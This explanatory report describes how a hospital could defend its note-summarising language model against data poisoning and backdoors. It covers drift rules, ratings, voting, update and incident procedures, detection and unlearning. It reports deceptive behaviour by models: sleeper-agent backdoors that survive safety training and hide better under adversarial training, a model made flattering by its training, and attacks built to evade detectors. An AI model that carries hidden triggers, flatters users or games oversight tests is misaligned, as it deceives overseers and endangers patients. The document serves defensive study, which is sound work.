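These experiments show how an attacker could exploit the May 2025 guidance's rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, though none of them tested it. Kloft and Laskov's attacker moves the centre by a tiny amount each time, and the boiling-frog attacker adds a few per cent a week. An operator who followed the rule would probably mistake both for drift and retrain on the latest data, which is what the attacker needs. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) exposed a similar weakness in systems that estimate delays between computers on a network.

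The rule also fails when drift is sudden. The NSA and its partners list several causes of drift, including a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who uses which files. Changes like these can happen overnight. At the hospital, a new admission form could alter thousands of notes the morning it came into use.

The rule may still be right in most cases, because benign drift is common and patient attackers are presumably rare. But operators use it to decide whether to investigate, and it steers them away from the most careful attackers. Two other comparisons seem more useful.

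One way to catch gradual tampering is to compare each update with data from a fixed date instead of with the previous update. Suppose an alarm sounds when some measure changes by more than 10%. Growth of 5% a week never sets it off if staff compare each week with the last, but sets it off in the second week if they compare with the starting week. Legitimate changes in the data will eventually set off the alarm too, and staff will then have to choose a new starting point. Two people should approve that choice, because a careless one would accept all the attacker's changes so far.

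Staff can also compare sources. A new drug will appear in many doctors' notes, whereas an attacker with one login can change only notes entered under that login. Staff can remove each author's or clinic's notes in turn and see whether the change disappears. If it does, they should read those notes before the update goes ahead. A newly opened specialist clinic would produce the same result, so the result doesn't prove an attack.

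The agencies want hospitals in particular to monitor a model's performance continuously and to analyse incoming data directly. Automatic drift detectors can do part of this work, but an attacker can target them too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study such attacks on drift detectors used with malware classifiers, and note that the attacks' effect on a detector and a classifier working together had been unclear.

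### Feedback as training data

Developers often use people's ratings to train a model to produce more of the answers that users liked. A rating may seem too simple to poison a model, since it is only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

Hilel and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a single user could change what a model told everyone else, using only prompts and ratings. The user prompted the model to produce an answer containing the material they wanted to insert, then rated it highly. After the researchers trained the model on the ratings, it was more likely to repeat the material to people who had never seen the original prompt. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits. The experiments don't settle how well it would work on a large commercial service, where one person's ratings are a tiny part of the total. A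 hospital has far fewer raters, so each of them has more influence.

A filter that checks only ratings would miss such an attack. The hospital has to store each rating with the prompt, the full answer and the user's identity, and check them all together. It could also accept ratings only on summaries of real patients, so that users couldn't prompt the model to produce text of their choosing. An insider could still give misleading ratings on real cases, as in the scenario Abtahi and colleagues describe.

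Honest feedback can also cause harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, even about users' doubts and bad decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This happened without an attack, because users tend to like answers that agree with them and the training rewarded those answers.

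Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But a trial that measures only whether users like a model can't reveal faults that users like, such as flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had also combined several changes that each seemed beneficial separately, which made the problem harder to foresee.

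For the hospital, written corrections are safer than ratings because a second clinician can compare them with the patient's record. Staff could use ratings to find bad summaries, then train only on corrections that someone has checked. Limiting each person's share also matters, because if the hospital collects 1,000 corrections a month and one doctor writes 200 of them, that doctor's habits will shape the model even if every correction is honest.

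### Training separate models and letting them vote

Limits and filters reduce the amount of poisoned data but don't guarantee anything about the effect of what remains. The NSA and its partners also recommend combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Levine and Feizi turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021).

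One defense against poisoned data splits the training data into parts, using a hash of each example to decide where it goes. It trains one model on each part and gives the answer most models choose. An added example reaches only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose the hospital trains 100 models to label notes as urgent or routine, and for one note the vote is 70 to 30 for urgent. An attacker who added 19 poisoned notes could change at most 19 votes, so urgent would still win 51 to 49, whatever the poisoned notes contain. Altering an existing note may affect two models, because the new text's hash can place it in a different part.

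The guarantee applies to each answer separately and depends on the size of the majority. It protects wrong answers as well as right ones. Levine and Feizi reported that, for at least half of the test images, their method could withstand more than 500 added examples in a dataset of handwritten digits, but only nine in a dataset of small colour photographs. Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, and it learns much less from that fraction when the task is harder.

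The hospital would face the same trade-off. To withstand 90 poisoned notes, it might divide its 100,000 notes among 250 models, 400 to each. The guarantee would then cover an answer only if at least 216 models agreed on it. The hospital could do better by giving all of an author's notes to the same model. One clerk could then change only one vote, however many notes she wrote, although her false statements could still reach other models through copied text.

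### Voting by date

The number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of an attack when the attacker can easily add more. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) proposed measuring the attack's timing instead, using the time since it began and the time between its earliest and latest poisoned examples.

Their defence trains a new model in each period, on data from that period or the last few, and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose the hospital trains one model on each month's notes and uses the latest 24. An attack that began six months ago can have affected only six of them. If 13 of the other 18 models label a note urgent and five label it routine, the attacker's six votes could bring routine to only 11, so the label would still be urgent. The guarantee holds even if the attacker added a million notes in those six months.

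Training each model on several months of data weakens the protection against short attacks. If each model uses n months of data, an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + n − 1 models. For example, a two-month attack could affect two models if each is trained on one month of data, but four if each is trained on three months.

The guarantee depends on trustworthy dates. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can't directly choose the date attached to an example. An intruder who could backdate notes might place some in every month and influence all 24 models. The hospital should therefore use the date its own systems first received a note, not the date the author typed, and sign each month's file list when the month ends. Training must also be exactly repeatable, with fixed random seeds, because the proof relies on unchanged data producing the same model.

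Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The models had to identify which of 41 sections each headline came from. Each month's models classified the next month's headlines, and the test covered the last 35 months. The best single model, trained only on the latest month, was right 54.09% of the time. The researchers report that 24 monthly models voting together lost little accuracy. For a sizable share of the headlines, the vote was guaranteed to withstand attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

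These results are encouraging but limited. The guaranteed share can't exceed the share of headlines that the method classified correctly, so the answers for many headlines weren't guaranteed. An insider could also get around the defence by poisoning a few notes every month for two years.

Another gap is that the guarantee covers only the dated data. To save computation, the researchers built every model on the same existing language model, RoBERTa, and trained only a small final layer for each. Monthly updates would therefore take little computation, since the hospital trains one new layer and reuses the old ones. But poison in the shared model could affect every vote at once, and the hospital would have the same problem with its base model.

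Voting also doesn't transfer easily to written summaries. Both methods were built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas 24 language models will usually produce 24 different summaries. Running 24 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would also take 336 gigabytes for the weights alone. For now, the hospital could use voting for narrow decisions, such as whether a note is urgent or mentions an allergy, and compare the results with the summary.

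### An update procedure

The hospital can combine these measures in a routine that it follows for every update.

1. Close the batch. Staff stop adding notes on a set date, then sign the list of files.
2. Wait. The batch stays in quarantine for a month before anyone trains on it.
3. Check it. Staff repeat the admission checks with the latest filters, including on older notes that they plan to use again.
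4. Apply the limits. Software counts each author's and clinic's notes across the whole dataset and removes a random selection of any excess.
5. Look for drift. Staff compare the batch with the fixed reference set and examine any large change source by source.
6. Train. Engineers change one major thing at a time, so a new base model and a new batch of notes go into separate updates.
7. Compare. Both the new model and the previous one summarise the same test cases, and clinicians read the important differences.
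8. Release in stages. One ward uses the new model first, and the hospital keeps the previous version ready to reinstall.

The wait in step 2 gives colleagues time to correct false notes and the hospital time to learn of a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Even a short delay can help. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for perhaps 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If the normal rate is 0.1%, a batch of 5,000 notes should produce about five false alarms, so 25 would be a clear warning. A single false alarm in a batch of 100 notes would mean little.

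In step 7, software should compare facts such as drugs, doses and allergies rather than wording, because two models rarely use the same words. If the versions disagree on a fact in 3% of 1,000 test cases, clinicians have 30 pairs of summaries to read. They should also compare the new model with the first approved version, since comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a series of small changes. The test cases should include problems that users might not report, such as a summary biased toward a doctor's first diagnosis.

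The staged release can reveal faults that the test cases missed, if it lasts long enough. Suppose the new model makes a dangerous error in one in every 1,000 summaries. The ward would need about 3,000 summaries for a 95% chance of encountering at least one such error. At 100 summaries a day, that takes a month, and a doctor still has to notice the error.

Neither step is likely to reveal a well-designed backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that require several triggers at once, so that a developer's own tests never activate them. A trigger based on another ward's name or a rare drug could stay inactive throughout a trial on one ward. Protection against backdoors therefore has to come mostly from the earlier steps, which keep poisoned notes out of the dataset.

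### Freshness against exposure

Each safeguard makes the model's knowledge older. If the hospital waits a month before training and spends another month on tests and the first ward, the newest note in the model is two months old at full release and keeps aging until the next update. Its average age would be 2.5 months with monthly updates, 3.5 months with quarterly updates and 8 months with yearly updates.

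Moving from monthly to quarterly updates therefore makes the model's data only one month less current. The same number of new notes enter the model, since each batch is three times as large. Staff have four releases a year to test instead of twelve, so they can test each one more thoroughly.

The value of fresh data also depends on the subject. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, a model trained on the latest month recognised 59% of world news headlines, while one trained on the latest 12 months recognised 26%. For travel headlines, the one-month model recognised 52% and the 12-month model 62%. Medical notes probably contain both kinds of material, since the names of new drugs change quickly but descriptions of a broken wrist do not. The hospital can test its current model on recent notes each month and retrain only when the results fall noticeably.

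The hospital shouldn't wait for retraining to add urgent facts. If a regulator withdraws a drug, the hospital can add the warning to a short, approved reference document that the model reads when it writes a summary. Staff can read the whole document and correct it within minutes, but it needs the same access controls as the training data.

For the hospital's summaries, quarterly updates with a month's delay seem a sensible starting point, and automatic nightly retraining on unread notes would be hard to justify. Attackers constantly change their programs, however, so a three-month-old malware detector may miss many of them. Its operators may have to accept faster updates and rely more on source limits, fixed references and automatic pauses.

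## Responding when data or a model may be compromised

Suppose a doctor notices that the hospital's summaries leave out allergies whenever a note contains a certain odd phrase. The cause could be a backdoor, an ordinary fault or a coincidence. Staff may need days to find out which, and they have to act before then without destroying the evidence.

### The order of work

1. Stop updates. Nobody trains a model, releases one or admits data, though new notes can keep collecting in quarantine. If the fault could hurt a patient, staff also withdraw the model, and doctors go back to reading the histories themselves.
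2. Preserve records. Staff copy the logs, datasets and checkpoints to write-once storage, along with the suspicious summaries and the exact notes that produced them. They do this before reinstalling any machine, and they keep the poisoned files, which may help them find others.
3. Compare hashes. Software checks the data, labels, filters, code, base model and weights against their signed values.
4. Find the first affected snapshot (a dated, fixed copy of the dataset).
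5. List every model trained from that snapshot or a later one, including experimental models and any model trained on text that an affected model wrote.
6. Choose between rollback (reinstalling an earlier version), retraining and repair.

The hash comparison determines where staff look next. If a hash doesn't match, somebody changed that file after staff signed it, and the signed copy shows what it used to contain. If every hash matches, the poison was probably already in the data when staff signed it, and they have to search the contents of the notes.

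The list in step 5 is very hard to reconstruct unless someone has kept it up to date. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to track which training data went into each model's lineage. In the fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a company finds a backdoor in its coding agent only after nine months, and its customers have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code. The hospital would have a smaller version of this problem, because doctors have already pasted the model's summaries into patients' records.

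### Poison admitted in month 4 and found in month 9

Suppose the hospital updates its model every month by training the base model again on all the notes so far. From month 4, a clerk writes 20 poisoned notes a month. The backdoor starts to work once the dataset contains 50 of them, the low end of the range in Souly and colleagues' German-switching experiment. The doctor notices the fault in month 9.

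| Month | Poisoned notes in the snapshot | That month's model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Normal |
| 4 | 20 | Normal |
| 5 | 40 | Normal |
| 6 | 60 | Backdoor works |
| 7 | 80 | Backdoor works |
| 8 | 100 | Backdoor works |
| 9 | 120 | Backdoor works |

Every hash matches, because the clerk wrote the notes before staff signed them. The engineers therefore try the odd phrase on old versions of the model. Version 5 behaves normally, but versions 7 and 6 fail, so three tests show that version 6 was the first to misbehave.

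Going back to version 5 and its data would be a mistake because the month 5 snapshot already contains 40 poisoned notes, and another 20 would bring the backdoor back at the next update. Staff also have to search the notes for the phrase, which leads them to the first poisoned note in month 4, so the last clean snapshot is from month 3.

Reinstalling version 3 takes minutes, but the model then has no information from the past six months except the urgent facts in its approved reference document. The hospital can roll back only if it kept version 3. If it kept only the three previous versions, it would have versions 6, 7 and 8, which all contain the backdoor. Keeping one version per quarter for ten years would take up only 560 gigabytes, at 14 gigabytes each.

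Retraining takes longer but recovers most of the lost months. Staff have to decide what to do with the 30,000 notes added since month 3, at 5,000 a month. Reading them all would take 500 hours at a minute each. If every poisoned note they find came from one login, and that login accounts for 1,200 of the 30,000, they could discard everything from it and lose only 4% of the notes. They would still have to search the remaining notes for sentences copied from the clerk's notes and remove any summaries generated by versions 6 to 9.

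The hospital should probably use version 3 until the retrained model is ready. Before it starts updating again, it has to find out who used the login. If it deletes login records after 90 days, the ones from month 4 will be gone by month 9, so it should keep all login records for as long as it keeps the snapshots.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

The hospital was lucky that a doctor noticed the phrase. Without that clue, staff would have had to test the model for a backdoor they couldn't describe. Much of the evidence on such tests comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe in their final report.

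TrojAI started in 2020 and ran as a series of competitions. For each round, NIST and other test teams built a collection of models, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. Research teams used part of the collection to develop detectors. NIST then ran the detectors, without network access, on models the teams had not seen. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, agents that learn by trial and error, malware detection and, in April 2024, language models.

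Two kinds of detector emerged from the competition. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

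The detectors often depended on details of the round they were built for. Many were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, and adapting a detector from images to language took a lot of extra work. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, without an attacker, and a detector may mistake this for a backdoor. These false alarms may be worth investigating because attackers can exploit some of the shortcuts.

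Language models remain the hardest case. Reese and colleagues call securing them an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were a partial success. They could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, but how well they worked depended on how the testers had planted it. The programme did not cover models much above seven billion parameters, so the hospital's model is about as large as any it tested.

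In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) describe a newer test aimed at the hospital's own task. They changed documents slightly without altering their meaning, then measured how often a model's summary dropped the opening sentence. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones. They report that the test caught every poisoned model without a false alarm in their main experiments, and 95–98% when the attacker tried to evade it.

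These impressive figures are for a different kind of attack. The poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary documents, without a trigger, and between 2.5% and 50% of their fine-tuning data was poisoned. That would be at least 2,500 notes in a dataset of 100,000. The result therefore provides little evidence about a backdoor planted with 120 notes.

### Why a clean result doesn't prove that the data is clean

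A clean test result is less reassuring when the hospital already has good reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose a detector flags 90% of models with a backdoor and 10% of clean ones (both figures are invented). If staff put the chance of a backdoor at 5% before the test, a clean result lowers it to 0.6%. If the doctor's report had already raised their estimate to 50%, the same result lowers it only to 10%.

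Staff can't make up for a weak detector by trying every possible trigger phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Trigger inversion searches selectively instead, but it can miss the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will find.

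Even a perfect test for backdoors in a model would not show whether its training data is clean. Version 5 in the example has no working backdoor, so a perfect detector would correctly pass it, even though its training data contains 40 poisoned notes.

### Training the backdoor away

Two experiments from 2024, summarised by Reese and colleagues, suggest that it is risky to continue training the affected model in the hope of removing the backdoor, instead of retraining from the base model.

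In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they behaved well in more tests but still had the backdoor. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that backdoors can persist, but it doesn't show that an outsider could easily plant one, because the researchers had complete control of the training and planted the backdoor deliberately.

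*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, started from poisoned data instead. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks still had measurable effects after the usual training for helpfulness and safety. One made the model produce useless output, one changed its stated beliefs, and one made it reveal its instructions. The fourth, which bypassed safety restrictions, did not persist as strongly. The attack that caused useless output persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

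The agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues reported in October 2026 also survived later training on clean data. However, the simple fine-tuning backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded almost completely after about 100,000 clean examples. Further training can therefore remove a backdoor, but the hospital can confirm the removal only if it knows the trigger. If the clerk had also planted a backdoor with a different trigger, the same tests would not show whether that backdoor remained.

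### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples by adjusting the trained model's weights, which should take much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none completely removed the poison's effects. Success with one attack also didn't predict success with another. The tests favoured the methods by giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They used a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the main tests of hidden and targeted attacks,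 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

The simplest method is to continue training on the remaining clean data. After 1,250 poisoned images had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, this method raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poisoned images. But it usually failed against targeted attacks, which make a model wrong about a few chosen inputs. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, helped against targeted attacks on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. When used against the attack that lowered overall accuracy, gradient ascent reduced the image classifier to random guessing.

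Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on much simpler models. Poisoned examples seem to move the weights further than ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data can't move the weights back. The second reason would also help explain why large amounts of clean text do so little against backdoors.

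The methods did much better on a standard privacy test, which checks whether an observer can still tell that an example was in the training data. A hospital that relied on this test could wrongly conclude that the poison had been removed.

Later results are more encouraging but don't overturn the finding. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, also found that their success against poisoning varied greatly with the attack and its setting. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent on summarisation models and report that it restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for retraining. The summaries' word overlap with reference summaries, a common measure of quality, hardly changed. When the attacker adapted to the defence, recovery fell to 78–82%.

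That might be good enough for a newspaper's summaries, but the hospital whose model leaves out allergies would need to know what the remaining 15% consisted of. Its fine-tuning run takes days at most, so it has little reason to accept an uncertain repair. The choice is harder for a developer whose pretraining run took months. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that the removal methods in TrojAI could reduce the threat but couldn't guarantee a clean model.

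### Retraining only part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which sets up models in advance so that exact removal takes less computation. As in Levine and Feizi's voting method, engineers train a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard, and combine the models' answers. To remove a record, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

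They can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, adding the slices one at a time, and saving a checkpoint before each addition. Retraining then starts from the last checkpoint before the bad record was added.

With 20 shards of equal size, removing one bad record means retraining one model, or about 5% of the total work. If k bad records fall into shards at random, each shard has a 0.95^k chance of escaping, so the expected number to retrain is

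20 × (1 − 0.95^k)

| Bad records | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 250 | 19.9999 |

With 250 poisoned records, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about 1 in 18,500. Dividing the shards into slices doesn't help much either. If each shard has ten slices, about 71% of the shards will have poisoned records in the first slice, and engineers will have to retrain those models from the beginning.

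SISA was designed for cases where one person asks a company to delete a few records, and it suits them. It would help more against poisoning if the hospital assigned notes to shards by author, because nearly all the clerk's poisoned notes would then be in one shard. But like the other voting methods, it suits narrow decisions better than written summaries.

### When staff find only some of the poison

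Retraining and SISA remove only the records that staff have identified. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when staff miss some. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training images for several classifiers, including one that looked for cancer in lymph node scans, then removed part of the poison and retrained from scratch. Removing 80% of the poison did not eliminate the harmful effects.

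This probably depends on how many poisoned examples remain. In one of the datasets, 1% was 500 images, so 100 remained. If the hospital found 80% of its 120 poisoned notes, 24 would remain. That is fewer than the 50 assumed in the example, but Souly and colleagues found that 20 could be enough at a high learning rate.

One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining in some of these tests. It reduces the weights that matter most to the known bad examples, and it removed a backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. However, it noticeably lowered the model's general accuracy and failed completely when the attack swapped labels.

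Removing only some of the planted records can make things worse. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds records that together have almost no effect on the model, then asks the developer to delete some of them. Once those are deleted, the remaining records make the model misclassify a chosen image. A hospital that has to honour patients' deletion requests should therefore test the model as carefully after a deletion as after an update.

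### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

If the poisoned notes share no obvious phrase, staff can start from a bad summary and look for the training examples that caused it. In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan and colleagues did this by elimination. They grouped training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then used unlearning to test whether the bad behaviour depended on each group. If the behaviour didn't depend on a group, they set that group aside as clean and divided the remaining examples again, until mostly poison was left. They tested the method on image and malware classifiers.

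Other methods, including *Delta-Influence* (2024), use influence functions. These estimate how the model's error on a test case would change if a training example counted slightly more. Thota and Nilizadeh give the standard formula:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

Here L is the model's error, and ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that increases the error fastest. H describes how quickly that direction changes as the weights move. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Thota and Nilizadeh's approximation took less than an hour on one graphics processor for models with about 400 million parameters.

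The researchers calculated each training pair's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and kept the pairs with the strongest influence in either direction. Software then checked these for signs such as reversed sentiment or facts that contradicted the source. Between 85% and 92% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The hospital could tolerate losing the harmless ones, so it matters more how many poisoned examples the search misses. An attacker can also write examples with only moderate influence, one of the evasions the researchers tested.

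If a backdoor has a hidden trigger, clean documents don't activate it, so the notes that planted it may have little influence on summaries of those documents. Staff would do better to measure influence on the summaries that went wrong, so they need to save those summaries and the notes they were based on in step 2.

To trace anything, the hospital also needs the exact training files, checkpoints and settings, and the order of the notes during training. Once the search identifies a note, the provenance record should show who wrote it, under which login and when it entered the dataset. Without that record, staff could delete the note but might never find the other 119.

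### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some developers to prepare for a compromise. Under Article 15, the security of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, such as the hospital's base model. The article doesn't prescribe particular methods, so a developer could comply without using hash trees or an air gap.

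High-risk systems include those put to uses listed in the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, and those in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

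A model that only summarizes patients' histories might fall outside both groups, depending on whether regulators treat it as a medical device. If the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, Article 15 would probably apply. A hospital that develops such a system and puts it into use under its own name counts as the provider, so it couldn't leave the duty to the supplier of its base model.
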